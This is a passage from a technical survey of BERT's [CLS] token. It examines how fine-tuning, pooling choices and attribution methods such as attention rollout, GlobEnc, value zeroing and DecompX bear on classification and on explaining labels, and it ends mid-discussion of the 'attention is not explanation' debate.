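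| QNLI | 52.8 | 49.5 | 84.4 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 52.7 | 64.6 |
| MRPC | 31.6 | 68.3 | 82.3 |
| QQP | 60.9 | 63.2 | 78.6 |

An untrained classifier can only guess, however informative its input, so the 49.1% for SST-2 doesn't show whether the pre-trained [CLS] vector contains anything about sentiment. With a trained classifier, Reimers and Gurevych got 84.1% on film reviews from an unchanged [CLS] vector. Training the classifier alone could therefore account for about 35 of the 43 points between 49.1% and 92.0%, and changing BERT itself for about 8. This division is rough because the two studies tested their models differently.

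Training from random weights worked on only two of the six tasks. The MRPC result of 68.3% is what a model would get by answering "same meaning" every time, and the QQP model didn't correctly identify a single matching pair. Kovaleva and colleagues used the standard fine-tuning settings, with only three passes over the data, which are probably a poor fit for training from random weights. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, particularly on a large task such as QQP. The 80.5% on SST-2 is about what averaged GloVe vectors achieve, so a model can reach it largely by recognising positive and negative words.

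#### Changes in attention

Kovaleva and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed attention most in the last two layers on nearly every task. They conclude that these layers encode the task-specific features behind the higher scores, but that doesn't follow. A layer's attention depends on the vectors it receives, and those vectors carry the accumulated changes from the layers below. Attention could therefore change most in the last layers even if fine-tuning altered every layer's weights equally. Budhraja and colleagues also found that BERT can learn to classify almost as well with no attention heads in its last layer.

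After fine-tuning, [CLS] doesn't seem to single out decisive words in the last layer. Kovaleva and colleagues found that in this layer it attends most to [SEP] on most tasks, and to punctuation on STS-B, RTE and QNLI. This would make sense if [CLS] had already collected most of the information needed for the task in earlier layers.

### The same information in other positions

The other final vectors also contain information about the label, so calling [CLS] the summary can be misleading. Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *PoWER-BERT*, tried predicting the label from other positions instead. Accuracy on SST-2 fell by an average of only 1.2 points from 92.4%, and the drop varied little between positions (standard deviation 0.23 points).

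They attribute this to "diffusion of information", in which attention mixes the vectors in every layer, so that the vectors come to contain much the same information. On SST-2, they found that the average cosine similarity between pairs of token vectors rose from layer to layer. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, likewise found that word vectors in a fine-tuned BERT generally move closer to the [CLS] vector, especially in the final layers.

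Similarity alone would be weak evidence, because very similar vectors, such as (10, 1) and (10, −1), can still differ in the number that matters for the label. The predictions from other positions are stronger evidence because they show that the vectors at those positions contain information about the label.

The final [CLS] vector is special mainly because the classifier uses it. The fine-tuning loss depends only on this vector, but all positions share the same weight matrices. If these matrices extract sentiment at the [CLS] position, they can easily do so at other positions.

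### Discarding word vectors

If the vectors become redundant gradually, a model should be able to drop more and more of them on the way up. PoWER-BERT does this to make BERT faster. In each layer it ranks the tokens by the total attention they receive,

$$s_j = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_{i} \alpha_{ij}^{h} ,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}^h$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in head $h$. It keeps the highest-ranked vectors and always keeps [CLS]. The ranking uses the columns of the attention maps, so it reflects how much all the tokens together draw on a word and not just how much [CLS] does.

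To decide how many vectors each layer should keep, Goyal and colleagues first multiply the vector at rank $k$ in layer $l$ by a learned number $r_l[k]$ between 0 and 1. They add a penalty to the training error:

$$\lambda \sum_{l=1}^{12} l \sum_{k} r_l[k] .$$

The factor $l$ makes the penalty for keeping vectors larger in higher layers. Each layer keeps as many vectors as the sum of its numbers, rounded up, and the model then trains again with the rest removed.

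For RTE, with inputs of 256 tokens, the twelve layers keep 153, 125, 111, 105, 85, 80, 72, 48, 35, 27, 22 and 5 vectors, a total of 868 instead of 3,072. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.4%, and the model ran 3.4 times as fast. Across the eight GLUE tasks, scores fell by 0.2 to 1.0 points and the model ran 2 to 4.5 times as fast. Goyal and colleagues tuned the penalty to keep the loss within one point, so the size of the loss was partly their choice. If rises and falls were equally likely, all eight scores would fall by chance only once in 256 times, so discarding vectors probably does lower accuracy slightly.

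The method removes vectors after a layer's attention step, so every word can pass on its content at least once before its vector is removed. In layer 12, [CLS] draws on the 22 vectors that layer 11 kept. The other four vectors that layer 12 keeps cannot affect the label, because no attention step follows.

The figure of 868 out of 3,072 overstates BERT's redundancy. Goyal and colleagues chose input lengths that fit roughly 99% of the texts and padded shorter texts with empty tokens, so many of the discarded vectors never represented a word. Accuracy still depends on which vectors the model keeps. In a test on SST-2 with fixed numbers of vectors per layer, accuracy was 88.3% when the model kept the most attended vectors, 85.7% with random positions and 85.4% with the first positions in the text. For sentences of more than 16 tokens, the lead over random positions grew from 2.6 to 4 points.

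As with pruned heads, retraining limits what we can infer about ordinary BERT. During retraining, PoWER-BERT can learn to move information out of a vector before discarding it, which a standard classifier does not need to do.

### Comparing [CLS], mean and max pooling

Since the information is spread over many positions, combining their vectors might represent the sentence better than using [CLS] alone. Mean pooling averages the final vectors of all tokens, and max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension across those vectors.

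Reimers and Gurevych compared all three by training Sentence-BERT in two ways: on about a million sentence pairs labelled for entailment, and on the human similarity ratings of STS-B. Each score is a correlation with the ratings in the STS-B validation set, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds. (The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.)

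| Pooling | Trained on entailment | Trained on similarity |
|---|---|---|
| mean | 80.78 | 87.44 |
| [CLS] | 79.80 | 86.62 |
| max | 79.07 | 69.92 |

In the models trained on similarity, max pooling is clearly worse. Mean pooling leads [CLS] by only 0.82 points, but the difference is probably real. In a related test, the scores of similarity-trained Sentence-BERT models varied by about 0.2 points between seeds. If the [CLS] version varies as much, the standard error of a difference between two averages of ten runs is about 0.09. Still, the lead is very small compared with the gap of more than 25 points between the two methods in a BERT without fine-tuning.

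#### MaxPoolBERT

*MaxPoolBERT* adds information to the [CLS] vector just before classification, and comes in three variants:

- The first takes the [CLS] vectors of the last three layers and keeps the largest value in each dimension.
- The second adds an attention layer with four heads, through which [CLS] draws once more on all the final token vectors.
- The full version applies max pooling over the last three layers to every token, then adds the extra attention layer.

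The paper reports that the full version gains an average of 1.25 points on GLUE and improves on seven of nine tasks, although its scores show improvement on at most six. The next table lists the tasks from the smallest training set to the largest. Each score is an average of three runs, and the standard errors are calculated from the spread between runs that the paper reports.

| Task | Ordinary BERT | Full MaxPoolBERT | Difference | Standard error |
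|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 49.77 | 55.40 | +5.63 | 4.2 |
| RTE | 63.42 | 66.06 | +2.64 | 1.5 |
| MRPC | 82.43 | 85.95 | +3.52 | 1.9 |
| STS-B | 88.47 | 88.22 | −0.25 | 0.3 |
| CoLA | 53.59 | 55.35 | +1.76 | 4.4 |
| SST-2 | 92.55 | 92.74 | +0.19 | 0.2 |
| QNLI | 90.96 | 90.73 | −0.23 | 0.3 |
| QQP | 90.65 | 90.65 | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| MNLI | 84.27 | 83.82 | −0.45 | 0.3 |

With three runs per model, a difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of these differences reaches 2. The average gain comes entirely from WNLI, RTE, MRPC and CoLA, which have small training sets and results that vary a lot. WNLI, the task that Devlin and colleagues left out, contributes more than a third of the total gain. Its validation set has 71 examples, so its gain is four more correct answers per run.

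Another comparison in the paper shows how large the noise is. With max pooling over only one layer, there is nothing to pool, so the full version should be the same model as the second variant. Yet the two scored 63.18 and 64.98 on RTE. Replacing max pooling with mean pooling made little difference on any task.

MaxPoolBERT may still help when training data are scarce, since four of the five smallest tasks improved. Confirming this benefit would take many more than three runs per task. The results on the larger tasks give no reason to replace the plain [CLS] vector.

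#### HelaBERT

Ekanayake and de Silva (2026), in *HelaBERT*, tested another way of combining vectors, on two BERT models that they pre-trained on Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. Their method first compares the [CLS] vector $c$ with each other token's final vector $h_i$:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\; v^{\top} \tanh(W_c\, c + W_t\, h_i),$$

where $H$ is the length of the vectors and $v$, $W_c$ and $W_t$ are learned. It turns the scores $a_i$ into two sets of weights, one with a softmax and one with a sigmoid, and computes a weighted average of the token vectors with each. A small network predicts the label from the two averages. The [CLS] vector only helps to set the weights, and the classifier never receives it directly.

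| Task | Change, 6-layer model | Change, 12-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| sentiment | +3.93 | +5.62 |
| news category | +3.05 | +0.12 |
| writing style | +0.50 | +0.02 |
| news source | −0.26 | −0.34 |

The changes are in points of F1, averaged over the labels, relative to a classifier that uses only [CLS]. On every task, the new method either beats that classifier or comes within about a third of a point of it. The other token vectors can evidently supply the information needed for classification, at least when fine-tuning prepares them to do so.

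The gains on sentiment are hard to judge. Ekanayake and de Silva ran each model with five seeds but report only the run with the best test score, without the spread across seeds. The best of five runs lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting only that run favours the method whose scores vary more. If one method had a standard deviation of 3 points and the other of 1, the first would appear 2.3 points better without being better on average. For the larger model, the sentiment gain corresponds to 31 more correct answers out of 513, which this effect would not easily explain. But the new method adds about 2.4 million parameters to that model. A comparison with an equally large classifier on top of [CLS] would show whether the pooling itself helps.

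### What [CLS] can see in ModernBERT

In BERT, [CLS] can attend to the whole text in every layer. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, a faster successor that allows this only in every third layer. In the other layers, each token attends only to a window of 128 tokens around it. The model accepts up to 8,192 tokens and [CLS] comes first, so in these layers it cannot draw directly on most of a long text.

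ModernBERT's base model has 22 layers, and [CLS] can attend to the whole text in seven or eight of them. In the others it can attend only to a window of nearby tokens, though information from distant words can still reach it through the tokens in between. A single sentence usually fits inside the window, so the restriction makes no difference. Warner and colleagues compared this design with full attention in every layer and found identical results on their test tasks. ModernBERT also drops next-sentence prediction, and still averages 88.4 on GLUE, compared with 84.7 for BERT-base.

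In *Add ModernBERT to Transformers*, one of the developers, posting as warner-benjamin (2024), argued that for this reason mean pooling could outperform [CLS] on texts of more than 128 tokens, and wanted it as an option for classification. The developer gave no measurements to support this conjecture. In the 2026 version of Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, ModernBERT classifiers still use [CLS] by default, with mean pooling as the alternative.

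Models that produce sentence vectors for search and comparison have mostly stopped using [CLS]. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, describe mean pooling as the most widely used method. They also point out that a feature with strength 0.1 in each of ten tokens has the same average as one with strength 1.0 in only one of them. A classifier that receives only the average cannot distinguish the two unless earlier layers have recorded the difference in some other way.

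A single vector may be too small to represent a long document. Warner and colleagues tested how well ModernBERT-base could find the right document in a collection of long ones, without training it on long documents for this task. It scored 27.4 out of 100 with one vector per document and 80.2 with one vector per token. The two versions were also trained differently, so the number of vectors may not explain the whole gap. A competing encoder called GTE scored 34.3 with one vector per document, and Warner and colleagues mention ModernBERT's local attention as one possible reason for its lower score. After both models had trained on long documents, they scored 44.0 and 44.4, so local attention doesn't appear to set a fixed limit on what the vector can contain.

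## Tracing words to the prediction through the classification token

To explain a label, we need to find which words influenced the final [CLS] vector. The obvious place to start is the [CLS] row of the last layer's attention weights.

### What the last-layer row looks like

In pre-trained BERT this row is broad. Clark and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to attention split evenly among $e^{3.89} \approx 49$ tokens, in segments of at most 128 tokens. In most other layers, the [CLS] row is about as broad as the rows of other tokens. Clark and colleagues suggest that the last layer differs because next-sentence prediction uses the final [CLS] vector, which must therefore represent the whole input.

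One head may be focused even if the average entropy is 3.89 nats. The average would be the same if eleven heads had an entropy of 4.2 nats and the twelfth had 0.5, with nearly all its weight on one or two tokens.

After fine-tuning, [CLS] attends most to [SEP] or punctuation in this layer, but its attention can still be spread over many tokens. For each kind of token, Kovaleva and colleagues recorded only the highest weight that any such token received in the text. If [SEP] gets 0.10 and thirty words get 0.03 each, [SEP] ranks first by this measure, although the words together get 90% of the attention. The finding about punctuation comes from looking through attention maps, not from a measurement.

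*Learning to Explain* keeps the 12 heads separate when it uses this row to find important words, so its network can learn to rely on a focused head. The network still takes input from only the last of the twelve layers.

### Positions are mixtures of words

By layer 12, the vector at the position of "film" also contains material from other words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* measured how much, using gradients. For the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, the contribution of the input word $x_i$ is

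$$c_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert} .$$

The numerator measures how strongly the vector responds to a small change in word $i$, and the denominator makes the contributions sum to 1. The experiment used pre-trained BERT-base and 408 sentence pairs from MRPC, averaging 58 tokens per pair.

| After layer | Median contribution of the word at its own position | Positions where another word contributes more |
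|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The word at a position therefore contributes about a tenth of the final vector there, which is still six times the 1.7% it would contribute under an even split. Most of the rest comes from nearby words.

The word a vector started from is nevertheless easy to identify. The researchers trained a linear transformation to map final vectors back to starting vectors, then picked the closest starting vector in the same text. This gave the right token 93% of the time. The two results are compatible because a vector can be closer to its own word than to any other single word, even if the other words together contribute far more to it.

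[CLS] draws mainly on the tokens around the middle [SEP], and the second sentence seemed to contribute more to it than the first. These measurements come from BERT before fine-tuning, so they don't show which words would decide a label on MRPC.

A different measure suggests much less mixing. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) splits the vector that leaves an attention step into a part from the token's own position and a part from the context, and compares their lengths:

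$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert + \lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert} .$$

The ratio was well below 0.5, so each attention step preserves more than it mixes. This result differs from the gradient measure's partly because of how the two measures add contributions. This measure adds the context's contributions as vectors, which can partly cancel, before taking the length. The gradient measure adds the lengths of dozens of separate contributions, so nothing cancels. Small amounts of mixing also accumulate across layers. If every layer kept 80% of what was at a position, only $0.8^{12} \approx 7\%$ would have stayed there through all twelve.

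The last-layer row is also incomplete because the residual connection preserves what [CLS] had collected by layer 11, and the attention weights in layer 12 don't show which words that information came from. Budhraja and colleagues found that BERT can learn to classify almost as well with no heads in the last layer, so the prediction may depend mostly on this earlier information. The feed-forward step then changes the combined vector again, and may amplify one word's contribution and suppress another's.

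### Different weights can give the same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* raises a more basic objection: for long inputs, many different sets of attention weights would have produced exactly the same output. Let $a$ be one row of $n$ attention weights and $V$ the table of $n$ value vectors with 64 numbers each, so that the head's output is $aV$. Suppose there is a nonzero row of numbers $x$ with

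$$xV = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j x_j = 0 .$$

Then $(a + \varepsilon x)V = aV$ for any number $\varepsilon$, and the new weights still sum to 1. The two conditions are 65 linear equations in $n$ unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists if the input has more than 65 tokens. The softmax makes every original weight positive, so the new weights are also positive if $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

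The "great film" head is a small example of this. It has four tokens and two-number value vectors, which gives three equations in four unknowns. One solution is $x = (-1.4,\ 0.65,\ -0.25,\ 1)$, and setting $\varepsilon = -0.25$ gives the alternative weights below.

| Token | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| great | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.16 |
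| [SEP] | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Head output | (1.11, 0.79) | (1.11, 0.79) |

The original weights suggest that the head concentrates on "great" and then [SEP], while the alternative weights suggest that [CLS] mostly attends to itself and ignores [SEP]. Both sets of weights would have the same effect on everything later in the model.

The proof matters less for sentence classification than for long documents. A sentence from a film review rarely has more than 65 tokens, and the MRPC pairs have 26 to 92. The proof also doesn't show that the head could have produced the alternative weights from its queries and keys. According to *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), taking the keys into account brings the weights closer to unique, but they still aren't always unique. The paper proposes a modified encoder layer that makes them unique.

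#### Effective attention

Effective attention is what remains of a row of attention weights after subtracting the part that has no effect on the output, which is the row's component along every direction $x$ with $xV = 0$. The remaining weights no longer have to sum to 1, and some can be negative.

On the Wikipedia segments used by Clark and colleagues, the middle-layer peak in attention to [SEP] disappears from effective attention, which fits the idea that heads attend to [SEP] when they have no function to perform. In one closely examined example, the attention to [CLS] disappeared too.

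Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested this on BERT-base models fine-tuned for five tasks. In the last-layer [CLS] row, [SEP] was no longer dominant, except on SST-2. Punctuation also lost weight, and more went to nouns, verbs and pronouns. Attention to [CLS] hardly changed, so the single example had been misleading on that point. They recommend effective attention over ordinary attention for studying what a model does.

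Their method has a problem with short texts. They treat the input length as the maximum length, 128 tokens in their experiments, so that the condition for non-unique weights always holds. But a short text reaches 128 only with padding tokens, which attention ignores. For texts of up to 64 tokens, effective and ordinary attention should be identical, as they were in the original Wikipedia test. MRPC pairs average 58 tokens, so probably more than half are this short. Yet the share of MRPC maps with vertical stripes fell from 46.7% to 16.6%. If half the maps had stayed the same, the share would have been at least about 23%. The padding therefore probably entered the calculation, and some of the apparent shift towards words may be an artefact.

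Effective attention also removes only the part of the attention weights that has exactly no effect on the output. In a short text, a [SEP] with a very short value vector can keep its full weight, although it adds almost nothing to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues handle this case better by multiplying weights by vector lengths.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

To trace [CLS] back to the words, we have to combine the attention maps of all the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of doing so. Both start by averaging the attention maps of each layer's heads into one table $W$, and both then allow for the residual connection by assuming that half of each vector comes from attention and half from the token's own previous vector:

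$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I ,$$

where $I$ is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Attention rollout multiplies these tables from the first layer upwards:

$$\tilde{A}_l = A_l\, \tilde{A}_{l-1}, \qquad \tilde{A}_1 = A_1 .$$

Take a model with two layers and the tokens [CLS], "great" and "film". In layer 1, every token gives 0.8 of its attention to "great" and 0.1 to each of the other two. In layer 2, [CLS] gives 0.6 to "film" and 0.2 to each of the others. With the residual connection included, the rows are:

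| Row | [CLS] | great | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Layer 1, great | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Layer 1, film | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Content from "great" can reach the final [CLS] vector by three routes. [CLS] can collect it in layer 1 and keep it, it can stay at its own position until layer 2, or it can pass through "film". Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the results:

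$$0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.45 .$$

The same calculation gives 0.20 for "film" and 0.35 for [CLS] itself. In the last attention map, [CLS] attends to "film" three times as much as to "great", but the rollout score of "great" is more than twice that of "film".

Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from the final [CLS] to each input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so products become minimums. For "great" this gives

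$$\min(0.60, 0.40) + \min(0.10, 0.90) + \min(0.30, 0.40) = 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.80 ,$$

and for "film" it gives 0.40. With more than two layers, routes can share pipes, and a maximum-flow algorithm has to ensure that no pipe carries more than its capacity. This is much slower, since the running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. Flow tends to give similar scores to a group of important tokens, while rollout separates them more sharply.

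#### How well they match word removal

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer encoder trained to predict from the beginning of a sentence whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". Like BERT, the model classifies from a [CLS] token. Abnar and Zuidema measured each word's importance by replacing the word with an "unknown" token and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the [CLS] scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

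| Scores taken from | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow are far better than the attention weights. The plain weights from layer 1 do almost as well, which makes sense because each position there still contains only its own word.

The layer-1 column also shows how fragile the comparison is. In that layer, rollout differs from the plain weights only in the residual term, which halves every weight in the [CLS] row and then adds 0.5 to the weight of [CLS] on itself. This leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must come entirely from the change in the rank of one token, [CLS].

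The advantage nearly disappears in a real sentiment classifier. In a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned on SST-2, the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. This test used only 100 sentences and a different measure of importance. But the change of measure doesn't explain most of the drop, because the same correlations with gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 in the small encoder.

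Several of rollout's assumptions could cause this. It weights attention and the residual connection equally, which contradicts the measured mixing ratios. It also averages the heads as if they were equally influential, and it ignores value vectors and the feed-forward step. Its scores are the same for every label, so they can't show whether a word counts for or against "positive". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses this last problem by combining attention maps with gradients for one label at a time.

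### Including more of each layer

#### GlobEnc

In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention weights in rollout with the lengths of the vectors that tokens contribute, and measured the share of the residual connection instead of assuming it. They also included both of a layer's normalisation steps, but left out the feed-forward step because it isn't linear. They added these components in stages and compared the resulting [CLS] scores with gradient-based importance on fine-tuned BERT-base models. The table gives average rank correlations.

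| Rollout with | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| attention weights, half for the residual connection | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| vector lengths and residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| the same and the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| the same and both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 |

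Vector lengths and the residual connection account for most of the gain. Including only the first normalisation ruins the result, apparently because each normalisation multiplies a few dimensions by extreme learned factors and the second largely undoes the first. Combining the layers also matters, since the last layer's scores alone reach only 0.41 on SST-2.

In Modarressi and colleagues' example "a deep and meaningful film", [CLS] draws mostly on itself in the first few layers and then increasingly on "meaningful". The correlations level off after only a few layers. The researchers conclude that BERT identifies the decisive words early, which fits the finding that its last layers can work without attention.

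GlobEnc's scores have a correlation of 0.77 with gradient-based scores. Whether gradients are a good standard is disputed, since different gradient methods often give different results.

#### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) measures how much [CLS] draws on a token such as "great" in one layer by setting the token's value vector to zero in all heads, recomputing the layer's output for [CLS], and taking the cosine distance between the new output and the old one. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do too. The comparison uses the layer's final output, so it includes the effects of the residual connection, both normalisations and the feed-forward step.

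In the "great film" head, zeroing "great" changes the head's output from (1.11, 0.79) to (0.20, 0.33). Zeroing [SEP] changes it only to (1.08, 0.76), despite its weight of 0.28.

The tests used sentences such as "Kristen [MASK] fixed this chair", in which BERT has to choose between "has" and "have". When the scores were combined across layers by rollout, their rank correlation with the effect of removing words was 0.26 in pre-trained BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning, the highest of all the methods compared. The correlations were −0.01 and −0.09 for GlobEnc, and −0.10 and −0.07 for plain rollout.

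These correlations are still low, and they describe what reaches the mask token. The prediction in this task doesn't use [CLS]. One can compute value zeroing the same way for the [CLS] row, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would explain a sentence label.

#### DecompX

Rollout reduces each contribution to a single number before passing it to the next layer. Suppose a word reaches [CLS] by two routes, contributing (1, 0) by one and (−1, 0) by the other. The contributions cancel, but rollout adds their sizes. *DecompX* avoids this by keeping the vectors. It writes every token's vector as a sum with one part for each input word,

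$$x_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} x_{i \leftarrow k} ,$$

and sends all the parts through the model separately. Once the attention weights are known, the attention step is a weighted sum, so it treats each part in the same way as the whole. The normalisation steps can divide each part by the spread of the whole vector. The method also distributes the model's constant terms (biases) among the words.

The feed-forward step needs an approximation because its function $f$ is nonlinear. For each unit with total input $z$, DecompX multiplies every part by the ratio $f(z)/z$. Suppose a unit receives 2 from "great" and −1.5 from "film", 0.5 in total. BERT's function turns 0.5 into about 0.35, a ratio of 0.69, so "great" gets 1.38 and "film" gets −1.04. The parts still add up to the true output, but they don't give the effect of removing a word. Without "film", the unit would receive 2 and output 1.95, a rise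 of about 1.6 rather than the 1.04 suggested by the part assigned to "film".

Finally, DecompX sends the parts of the [CLS] vector through the tanh layer and the classifier. This gives each word a positive or negative score for each label, and a label's scores add up to the number that goes into the softmax.

The test masks the words a method ranks highest and measures the average drop in the predicted label's probability across different percentages of masked words. All the models are fine-tuned BERT-base.

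| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 |
| gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 |
| integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 |

Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. ALTI resembles GlobEnc but measures contributions by distance instead of length. On SST-2, GlobEnc does about as well as gradient × input, the measure it had closely matched. DecompX is clearly ahead on every task. When the test instead kept only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, accuracy on SST-2 fell by just 2.64 points from 92.89%.

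Some of this lead comes from the signs of the scores. DecompX can mask the words that support the predicted label and leave those that oppose it, whereas the other methods, as used here, rank words by the size of their effect in either direction. On SST-2, average accuracy under masking fell to 40.8%, below chance, as expected if mainly opposing words remained. The paper's own comparison also suggests that the signs matter, since leaving out the classifier, and with it the signs, reduced the score more than leaving out the feed-forward step or the biases. A fairer test would compare DecompX with gradient scores that also keep their signs.

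The classifier also makes the scores specific to a label. In an MNLI example with the label "entailment", the earlier methods highlighted the words "or bolted". DecompX shows that these words mattered for "contradiction" and not for the label BERT predicted.

### Replacing and blocking what reaches [CLS]

The methods described so far calculate contributions from a model's normal run or remove one token from one layer at a time. Two recent experiments outside sentence classification change the information passed within a model and observe its final answer.

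*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) uses activation patching on a vision transformer that counts objects in images. The method runs the model on two images, copies one token's vector from the first run into the second at a chosen layer, and lets the second run continue. Copying in a token that shows an additional object changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. By the later layers, the relevant information from that position has presumably already spread to the rest of the model. The study also swaps the CLS tokens between the two runs.

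Suppose we swap the [CLS] vectors of "great film" and "awful film" at some point in BERT. Before layer 1, the vectors are identical, so the swap changes nothing. After layer 12, it swaps the predicted labels, because the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector. The first layer at which the swap changes the label would show when the [CLS] vector contains enough information to determine the label.

Blocking particular attention links can show where the information came from. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) does this for a model that chooses between named options, each with its own marker token. It blocks one kind of link in every head, either in all layers or in four consecutive layers at a time. One test stops a marker from attending to its option's name, and another stops it from attending to the option's description. Blocking any links could disrupt the model, so the design includes controls that block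 other links in the same layers.

The same design would suit [CLS], with its links to sentiment words as the target and its links to equally distant neutral words as the control. Blocking usually sets an attention weight to zero before the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, so it also increases attention to the other tokens. In the "great film" head, blocking "great" gives an output of (0.36, 0.61), while value zeroing gives (0.20, 0.33).

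Blocking the direct links from [CLS] to a word doesn't remove the word's influence either. In the two-layer example, 0.12 of the 0.45 that rollout assigns to "great" reaches [CLS] through "film". To stop that as well, one would have to block the link from "film" to "great" in layer 1.

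## Testing whether the token's attention explains the label

Suppose a classifier learns from film reviews in which satisfied critics mostly write "film" and disappointed ones write "movie". It relies on this difference alone, so it labels "great film" positive. An explanation that highlights "great" is plausible, because people would give the same reason, but it isn't faithful, because the model would also label "awful film" positive. A faithful explanation would highlight "film", though people would find it implausible.

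Comparing an explanation with people's reasons therefore tests its plausibility, but testing its faithfulness requires evidence about what the model used, which is much harder to get.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known tests predate most work on BERT's attention and use a simpler network. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information along from each word to the next. Their main model reads in both directions and produces one vector $h_t$ per word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a classifier predicts the label from the average:

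$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha).$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ have the same role as the [CLS] row of one head in BERT's last layer. Jain and Wallace argue that if these weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

For the first test, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.40 means that the measures agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. The table gives averages for one label in each task.

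| Texts | Gradients, recurrent network | Word removal, recurrent network | Gradients, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentences from film reviews, negative | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| whole film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| posts about baseball or hockey, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| hospital records, acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

In the last column, the network processes each word separately before the attention layer, and the agreement is much better. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network lowers the agreement by mixing words, because each attention weight then applies to a vector that may contain information from the whole text.

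They acknowledge that gradients and word removal don't measure a word's true importance either, and that a text's many unimportant words could lower $\tau$ by adding noise. But noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and word removal, which is generally higher by more than 0.2.

For the second test, they kept the trained network fixed and replaced only the attention weights. Shuffling these at random often changed the prediction very little. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", yet the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both. The exception was records of diabetic patients, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because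 a few words are decisive.

#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first result but not the second. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each text, so they didn't show that any trained network would produce them. Such weights are also easy to find, because an average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and many combinations of 179 weights produce the same single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that people use attention as *an* explanation, and the existence of another doesn't make it false.

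They propose checking first whether a task needs attention at all, by training the network with equal weights on all words. They then trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while using different weights:

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b).$$

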